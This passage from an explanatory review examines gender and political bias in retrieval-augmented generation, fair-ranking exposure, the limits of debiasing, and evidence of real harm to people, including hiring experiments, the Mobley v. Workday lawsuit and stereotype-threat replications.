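Since a generator tends to follow the documents it receives, engineers could try to correct biased answers by changing which documents the retriever picks. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining an embedding model to favour documents about women. The answers changed in a regular way, and the best retriever was usually biased itself.

### One measure for every component

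Kim and colleagues score the whole system and each of its parts on the same scale, from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). They adapted the rank bias measure that Rekabsaz and Schedl used to compare rankers, reversing its sign. The score is the share of documents or answers that give information about a woman minus the share that do so for a man, so a text about both or neither counts as 0. GPT-4o-mini labelled the texts.

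The researchers write E for the score of the closest document that the embedding model finds for each test question, L for the generator's answers without documents, and R for the answers of the complete system. E therefore partly reflects the document collection. They relate the scores as follows:

R = s × E + L + ε

The sensitivity s is how much the answers shift when the documents shift. If s is 0, the gender of the people in the documents has no effect on the answers, and if s is 1, any change in E passes fully through to the answers. The noise term ε covers everything else, such as a document that is too irrelevant to use.

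The same embedding model made Llama 8B more biased towards men than it was without documents (a score of −0.62), but made Llama 70B slightly less biased towards men (−0.56). The researchers had to vary E and measure R to find s.

The researchers started with GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million parameters. For each of 172 training questions, they collected relevant documents about women and about men, then trained the model to place the question closer to those about women. Too much of this training would make the model worse at searching, so in some versions they changed only the last few layers, and in others they averaged the new parameters with the old ones. Different settings produced 60 models for gender and 60 for politics, each trained in less than two hours on a graphics processor. They connected 20 models from each set to six generators, making 240 systems. For all six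 generators, R rose roughly linearly with E.

### Why a neutral retriever is not enough

With the original embedding model, E was −0.25 and Llama 8B's R was −0.62. R reached zero when E was 0.38. The slope between these two points is:

s ≈ (0 − (−0.62)) / (0.38 − (−0.25)) = 0.62 / 0.63 ≈ 0.98

This calculation uses only two reported points, whereas the paper's own fit uses all 20 embedding models. It suggests that nearly all of any change in the retrieved documents carries over to the answers. It also suggests that with a perfectly neutral embedding model (E = 0), R would be about −0.37, so if every answer names one person, 69% of the answers would still name men. Neutral retrieval would therefore remove only about 40% of the original bias. To remove the rest, the embedding model would have to lean towards women about as far as the system leans towards men when the embedding model is neutral.

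A company could connect its chatbot to a retriever that passes every fairness test and still get biased answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that making each component fairer may not be the best way to make the system fair.

The embedding model could correct the bias of a much larger generator. Llama 405B, which is about 3,700 times as large, gave balanced answers when E was 0.32. This is partly because the generator had to give one name, any suitable name was correct, and the prompt contained a document that often supplied one. A generator that writes a long essay from several sources may be harder to steer.

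R is also an average over all the questions, so a system that named only men as athletes and only women as novelists could score zero even though it followed a stereotype every time.

### Political bias and the cost of correction

On the political scale, which runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), the original embedding model scored −0.43. The last column below applies the same two-point arithmetic as before:

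| Generator | R with the original embedding model | E at which R is zero | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 405B | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

Most of the generators responded less to political documents than to documents about men and women, and they differed much more from one another. Kim and colleagues suspect that the larger Llama models follow the text in their prompts more closely. Qwen 2 7B had such a strong political leaning and responded so little to the documents that no embedding model could bring its bias to zero. The political scores are also less certain, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators about a document's leaning only 60% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 64% of the time.

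These differences mean that engineers have to retune the embedding model whenever they change the generator. Suppose a company corrects a Mistral system by raising E to 0.53 and later replaces Mistral with Llama 405B. On the estimated line, R would then be about 0.49, so the new system would lean as far conservative as an uncorrected one leans liberal.

The correction did little harm to search quality. On seven standard search tests, the original model scored 0.526 on a measure of how relevant the top result is. The models that balanced gender scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and those that balanced politics scored between 0.481 and 0.526. The researchers also tried amplifying the part of each query's embedding that points towards the word "female", which needs no retraining. This balanced the answers too, but the quality score fell to 0.419 or lower.

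Every test used two groups, one kind of bias at a time and a single retrieved document. An engineer would also need test questions that resemble what users ask. Small changes in the document collection mattered less. An embedding model that gave balanced answers on a collection split evenly between men and women still did so when the researchers shifted the split slightly.

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* extends the linear model to several documents by giving each position p in the prompt its own weight:

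R = Σₚ wₚ × Eₚ + L + ε

The weights depend on the generator. On questions about gender, Llama 8B relied most on the first documents and Qwen 2.5 7B on the later ones. The researchers used the weights to choose documents that should keep R between −0.1 and 0.1. The measured bias fell within that range in 17 of 24 combinations of generator, topic and number of documents. With two documents, Llama 8B's gender score went from −0.80 to 0.02. Gemma 2 9B was the least predictable, and with five documents its score improved only from −0.42 to −0.25.

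In most cases, this method reduced relevance more for gender than for politics, because most of the biographies in the collection were about men. The gender selections scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant documents available and 0 means the least relevant of 20 candidates.

### Exposure and fair ranking

Researchers on fair ranking start from the people or documents in the list and ask how much attention each one gets. They call this attention exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a common formula in which exposure falls with the position j:

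exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The first six positions get 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. In their example, three men apply for a software job with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, so a gap of 0.03 in relevance costs the women 45% of the exposure that the men get. (The paper gives the loss as 30%, which doesn't match its formula.)

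A website could show the men first to half of the employers and the women first to the other half. Both groups would then have an average exposure of 0.55. If each applicant's relevance is weighted by exposure, employers would lose only about 0.6% of the list's total value.

Exposure drops much more steeply in a RAG system. If only three documents reach the generator, the women in this example get no exposure.

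Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested random ranking in 12 RAG systems on seven tasks. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the embedding study.) Their retriever draws documents one at a time, with probability proportional to exp(r^α), where r is the document's relevance score on a scale from 1 to 2. When α is 1, the top document is 2.7 times as likely to come first as the bottom one. When α is 8, the order hardly ever changes. For each request, they drew 100 rankings and gave the generator the first five documents of each.

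A little randomness in the rankings usually did no harm and sometimes helped. All 12 systems did at least as well with mildly random rankings as with fixed ones on a writing task based on news articles, and eight did on a classification task based on academic papers. Kim and Diaz suggest that a fixed ranking can permanently exclude useful documents, and that some high-scoring documents distract the generator. When the rankings were almost completely random, all 12 systems did significantly worse on the writing task. The generators also used fewer of their documents as the rankings became fairer.

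This is fairness between individual documents, and the study didn't look at gender or race. If a retriever gives biographies of women lower scores, a lottery based on those scores still favours biographies of men. Kim and colleagues tried a similar lottery on their gender questions and saw no change in E, because even the top eight documents were mostly about men.

*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) found the same problem and tried two remedies. The document collection had 2,400 Wikipedia biographies of women and 2,400 of men. GPT-4o-mini received five at a time and had to name role models or influential people in a field. One remedy was a quota that filled about half the places with women. The other was a lottery that tracked exposure and adjusted the odds to bring women's share to 50%.

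| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Plain lottery | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Quota | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Lottery with exposure target | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Utility here measures how many of the people in the answer the model correctly cited from its documents. The lottery with a target came closest to equal exposure, but utility fell by 25.5 points, which Tikoo attributes to less relevant biographies moving up. The lottery also overshot in the answers, where 63% of the cited sources were about women. The quota raised women's exposure less but did not reduce utility. Their exposure stayed below half because the quota filled places without regard to position. Two women in the last two of five places get 28% of the exposure by the formula above, close to what Tikoo measured.

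The study is small, with 80 trials per method and one inexpensive generator. The balanced collection also made the task easier than it would be for most organisations, which don't have an equally good document about a woman for every document about a man.

### Bias that survives a repair

A correction can improve a bias score without removing the bias the score was meant to detect. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this for word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They examined a method by Bolukbasi and colleagues that finds the direction separating "he" from "she" and sets every gender-neutral word's position along it to zero, so that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

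But after the repair, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg sorted the repaired embeddings of the 1,000 words that had the strongest gender lean before the repair into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time. A classifier trained on 1,000 repaired words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. For a second repair method, which trains new embeddings from the start, the figures were 85.6% and 96.5%. A résumé filter built on such embeddings could still learn to prefer men, even though the standard test would show no bias.

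*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) offers an explanation based on how people describe themselves online. Bias in these descriptions is spread over many related directions, and an explicit label such as "female" picks out only a few of them. Removing more directions also removes useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) erased gender from BERT embeddings of biographies, which reduced a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender from 99.4% to 54.1%, barely above chance. But accuracy at guessing a person's occupation from the same embeddings also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. A milder setting kept occupation accuracy at 65.5%, which is still a heavy loss for a system that has to find people by occupation.

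Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they don't try to erase gender from the embeddings, and they judge the repair by the whole system's answers. The warning still applies when someone uses their method for a new purpose. An embedding model that balances the names of famous people may not treat a résumé that mentions softball the same as one that mentions football, and nobody has tested whether it does.

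### What should zero mean?

The linear model can steer a system towards any target within its range, so someone has to pick one. Suppose that women are 30% of a country's chief executives but the subject of only 15% of the documents about chief executives. Using the estimated line for Llama 8B, an engineer could aim for any of these:

| Target | Women in the answers | R | E needed |
|---|---|---|---|
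| Equal numbers | 50% | 0 | 0.38 |
| The country's executives | 30% | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| The documents | 15% | −0.70 | −0.33 |

A nearly neutral embedding model would be right for only the second of the three targets. Kim and colleagues aim for equal numbers. Singh and Joachims point out that people searching for pictures of a "CEO" may expect the results to show the real proportion of women. They doubt that any single definition of a fair ranking suits every use.

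In rankings of people, the main dispute is whether exposure should depend on merit. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that some definitions of fairness account for merit and others deliberately leave it out. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) treats equal exposure for each group and exposure in proportion to relevance as separate targets, since one group may produce more relevant documents than another. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) describes the proportional target chosen for that research competition as an assumption.

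For the six job applicants, the choice between equal and proportional exposure hardly matters. Equal exposure would give the women as much exposure as the men, and proportional exposure would give them 96% as much, whereas the ordinary ranking gives them 55% as much. The two targets diverge when relevance differs more, and then the source of the relevance scores matters. Singh and Joachims remark that the men's small advantage could exist because 3% of employers are prejudiced. In that case, proportional exposure would preserve the effect of the prejudice.

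A target of zero bias is even harder to justify for politics. One question in the FARO study (the work on several documents) is how animal agriculture affects society and the environment. The liberal answer is that it does significant environmental harm and that people need to eat more plants. The conservative answer is that eating meat is a personal choice and that farming is valuable to the economy. The liberal answer combines a factual claim with a recommendation, and a system that picked each side half the time would not necessarily be more accurate or more useful.

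As with Diff-Bias, a score of zero can also mean that the system never chose a side. Without documents, Mistral 7B refused every gender question in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and scored exactly 0. With one document, it answered almost every question and scored −0.78. The study therefore recommends reading the bias score together with the refusal rate. It also says equal numbers are a target for its specially designed questions, not a general rule.

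### Repair or curation

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to choose and document their training data before building a model. Correcting the retriever takes hours instead of years of reading, and it works on systems that already exist. It is also supported by experimental results, which the curation proposal lacked in 2021. Unlike preference tuning, it doesn't require retraining the generator.

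However, the repair corrects only the biases that people have thought to measure. Kim and colleagues needed labelled documents about two known groups, so their method would not help a community that the engineers had never considered. "Stochastic Parrots" identified the same limit in audits. It recommended seeking out missing communities, which could add documents that reranking cannot supply.

Curation and repair can also support each other. FARO lost relevance on gender because the collection had too few suitable biographies of women, so an organisation that added good ones would lose less relevance when balancing its results. This would mean curating the document collection, whereas Bender and colleagues wrote about training data.

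The demand for documentation in "Stochastic Parrots" applies more directly here. The researchers chose the target in each of these experiments, and the company would choose it in a commercial product. Neither a user nor the next engineer could tell from the answers whether the company had aimed for equal numbers of men and women executives or for the real proportion. A short record of the target, the groups, the test questions and the generator would let them check the choice and dispute it.

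## Do the predicted harms reach people?

Correcting a retriever can reduce its bias score to zero, but this helps people only if the bias was harming them or would have. Bender and colleagues predicted several harms: search results that reinforce stereotypes, unseen discrimination in selection, distress among readers, and a build-up of stereotypes from one model to the next. Researchers have tested how people react to some of these, but often used image searches, exam instructions or simulated advice instead of text from a language model.

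### Search results and stereotypes

Bender and colleagues based their warning about query expansion on Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. In 2011, Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography at the top of the results, although nothing in the query was sexual. Google later changed the results. Noble also discusses Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. Roof wrote that he had searched for "black on White crime" and found the website of a white supremacist group.

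The first case shows that a search engine gave the public degrading results, which is a representational harm whether or not it changed anyone's mind. The second is weaker evidence, because a murderer's account of his own radicalisation can't show what he would have done after seeing other results. Both searches took place years before Google added BERT to its search engine in 2019, so the cause was the ranking, the available web pages or both, not a modern language model.

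In 2022, the psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio tested whether skewed search results change what people think. They showed people image results for occupations that were probably unfamiliar to them, such as "peruker", an old word for a wigmaker. Those who saw mostly men were more likely to picture such a worker as a man and to choose a man for the job than those who saw a balanced set. In 2025, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues reported that looking up occupations on Google Images strengthened people's belief that the women in a job are younger than the men and affected their hiring preferences.

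These experiments support the claim that a retriever can reinforce a stereotype without a generator. They probably overstate the effect of an ordinary text search, because a photograph shows a person's apparent gender at a glance, and Vlasceanu and Amodio compared heavily male results with balanced ones. The difference that Rekabsaz and Schedl found between BERT's results and BM25's was so small that few users would notice it.

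### Reviewers who follow biased advice

A recruiter usually sees a biased ranking of job applicants before it affects anyone. In a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Regulators and companies often treat this review as a safeguard because they assume a person will notice and correct a program's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 528 people in the United States, recruited online.

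Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the résumés belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships in student and cultural associations indicated each man's race. The study covered 16 occupations, including well-paid ones, such as construction manager, and poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper.

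The researchers simulated the AI advice, but they took one level of bias from real embedding models. They repeated Wilson and Caliskan's ranking test on the new résumés with the same three models, and the simulated adviser favoured white candidates at the same rate as the models. In other rounds, it favoured the other candidates at that rate, recommended only white candidates, or recommended only the others.

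Since participants had to choose three people and only four were qualified, every valid choice contained either two white men and one other, or the reverse. The table shows how often white men were the majority:

| Simulated advice | Well-paid jobs: advice favours white men | Well-paid jobs: participants do | Poorly paid jobs: advice favours white men | Poorly paid jobs: participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
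| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Embedding models' rate | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| That rate reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| No white men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants copied moderately biased advice almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and held back a little only when it was extreme. If p is the share of choices with a white majority, each qualified non-white candidate's chance of an interview is:

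chance = 1 − p/2

For well-paid jobs, a non-white candidate's chance of being chosen was about 75% without advice. It fell to 62.5% with advice based on the embedding models, while a white candidate's chance rose to 87.5%. With the most extreme advice, the non-white candidate's chance was 55%. The headline figure of 90% doesn't mean that participants rejected 90% of non-white candidates, since the task made them choose at least one.

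Distrusting the advice did little to reduce its influence. Participants who rated it as poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose a white majority for well-paid jobs when all the recommended candidates were non-white. Hiring experience made no detectable difference either, although many participants had only a little. Participants who took an Implicit Association Test before choosing seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who contradicted racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

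The design made it easy to follow the advice. When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and the employer loses nothing by following it. A harder test would have the adviser recommend a weaker white candidate over a stronger Black one. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which the researchers excluded, so some were not reading carefully. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might take more care, or might have even less time.

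The experiment is still the closest link between a dense retriever and a decision about people. It shows that the retriever's bias could keep applicants from getting interviews, even without a generator. It doesn't directly support the other route in the 2021 argument, in which people read stereotypes and then discriminate, because participants saw no stereotypes, only which candidates the program recommended.

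Whether applicants would be worse off overall also depends on how recruiters behave without the program. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Their participants showed no such preference, but people who know they are in a study may behave better than employers. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT, describes a field study by Pisanelli in which screening by a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. Even a biased program can therefore reduce discrimination if it replaces a more biased employer's judgment. It could also do more damage than one employer, because many companies may use the same program.

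### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may show whether automated ranking has harmed job applicants. Derek Mobley and three other plaintiffs are suing Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. The plaintiffs first alleged discrimination by race, age and disability and later added sex, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Much of the case rests on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful if it puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it.

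One plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and screen applicants out on that basis. Her claim resembles the problem of gender information that remains after names are removed.

Judge Rita Lin's rulings so far have decided which claims may go forward, not whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she called the software's effect on applicants over 40 the critical issue, which the court has yet to decide. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

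More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger groups of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that:

- it made none of the hiring decisions, which belonged to the employers
- there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined
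- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections
- applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not

These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The reviewers' experiment weakens the first argument, since a person who makes the final decision may simply repeat the program's preference. But that experiment used simulated advice and equally qualified candidates, so it can't show what Workday's customers did.

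The suit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. A dense retriever could do all three tasks, but so could a program that counts matching skills, and it is unclear from the public descriptions whether the features compare embeddings. The case is therefore not yet evidence that embedding-based ranking has harmed anyone. Even if the plaintiffs win, researchers will need to know how the features work before they can attribute any harm to a retriever.

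### Stereotype threat

Bender and colleagues expected machine-written stereotypes to harm readers from the stereotyped group directly, and cited research on stereotype threat. The best-known finding of that research is that women do worse on a mathematics test when reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. Psychologists have since repeated such experiments with far more people, registering their methods in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

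Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, describe eight repetitions of a 2005 study by Michael Johns, Toni Schmader and Andy Martens. In the original, women did worse when the researchers presented a test as a measure of gender differences. The usual measure of such an effect is:

d = (average score under threat − average score without it) / standard deviation

| | Women tested | d | 95% confidence interval |
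|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Replications | 822 | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

An effect of −0.82 would move an average woman down to about the 21st percentile of women who took the test without the threat. The new estimate would leave her where she was, and the largest drop within its confidence interval would move her only to about the 44th. Women scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than men overall, but the threat did not widen the gap.

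*A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* also found that reminding Asian women of their gender or ethnicity did not change their performance in mathematics. A registered study of 2,064 Dutch high school students found no effect on girls either, according to National Review.

In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, says critics confuse the experience of threat with its effect on test scores. She argues that a woman can be anxious about the stereotype and still do well, especially on an easy test. She points to nine studies with more than 8,500 participants in which people from many kinds of groups reported worrying that others would devalue or mistreat them. She also cites a new meta-analysis in which the effect on women's math performance has weakened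 over time but the effect on Black people's test performance seems to persist. A large experiment with Black students is under way.

One reader replied to Murphy that this changes the theory. The reader argued that stereotype threat originally meant that people confirm the stereotype by their behaviour, and that the replications have refuted this. In the 1995 definition the reader quotes, people are only "at risk" of confirming a stereotype, so the definition doesn't settle the dispute.

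Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper lists stereotype threat as a psychological harm and does not mention test scores. A reader who feels belittled by a chatbot's answer is harmed even if she does equally well in her next exam. But the replications remove the best-known evidence that such moments also damage women's performance, and so remove one way a representational harm might have become an allocational one. None of these experiments used machine-written text, so they don't show whether generated stereotypes can cause this harm. They also don't address microaggressions, the other psychological harm the paper lists.

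### Stereotypes in later training data

The last step of the 2021 argument is a loop, in which models write stereotyped text and developers then train new models on it. A simple calculation shows how far such a loop could go. Let h be the percentage of doctors described as "he" in text by people, m the share of machine-written text in each new training dataset, and a the number of percentage points by which a model exaggerates what it learned. The percentage in the dataset for generation n is then:

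xₙ = (1 − m) × h + m × (xₙ₋₁ + a)

After many generations, it settles at:

x = h + a × m / (1 − m)

If h is 70% and a is five points, a dataset would settle at about 71% when 20% of it is machine-written, 75% when half is, and 90% when 80% is. The loop therefore has a large effect only when machines write most of the text.

It can also run in the other direction. If alignment training makes a model write about women more often than its training data does, as seemed to happen with OLMo 3, then a is negative and each generation of text becomes less male. But a bias that developers have not noticed would still grow.

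Laboratory experiments show that the predicted loop could occur with a generative model as its source. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare patterns disappeared first. The same year, Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot reported, working mainly with image data, that repeated training on model output can reduce fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the first dataset is unbiased. These experiments do not show that the loop has made commercial chatbots more prejudiced. To test that, researchers would need to know how much of each new model's training data earlier models had written, and companies keep this secret.

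### Bias scores and hidden rankings

There is much less evidence about harm to people than about bias in models, and some critics conclude that bias scores are a poor guide to harm. The scores usually measure something several steps removed from any effect on a person. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in the programs built on them. Evidence about effects on people can also be unreliable. The stereotype threat effect seemed large and well established, but it vanished in replications with bigger samples.

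This objection is stronger against tests of word associations than against tests of selection. In the hiring experiment, reviewers' choices reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost unchanged, so the gap in how often a program recommends two equally qualified groups may be a fair estimate of the gap in how often they get interviews. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, current chatbots shortlisted applicants with Black and white names at almost the same rate, so a recruiter who copied those choices would add almost nothing to discrimination by name.

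Defenders of the critique can reasonably argue that the lack of proven victims doesn't show that rankings are harmless, because, as Bender and colleagues warned, people seldom notice when a biased program judges them. In the Workday case, an applicant receives a rejection or hears nothing, whether or not the employer used a ranking feature. Workday uses this similarity to argue that the features did not cause the rejections, but it also means that applicants can't tell from their own experience whether software ranked them. The company has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that the judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the results.

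A lack of complaints is therefore evidence about some harms but not others. Someone who gets a degrading answer from a chatbot or search engine can save and publish it, as Noble did, so few reports of such answers would be some evidence that they were rare. An applicant whom a retriever ranked 200th has nothing to publish, so a lack of complaints from such applicants isn't evidence for or against discrimination in the rankings.

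An employer could test whether the predicted harms reach applicants by switching a ranking feature on for a random half of its vacancies and comparing who gets interviews in each half. This would measure the combined effect of the software and the recruiters. The employer would have to ask applicants for their age, race and gender, and hide the answers from both the software and the recruiters. In the Workday case, the company says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't record applicants' ages. If that is right, nobody can use the data to do the equivalent calculation for age.
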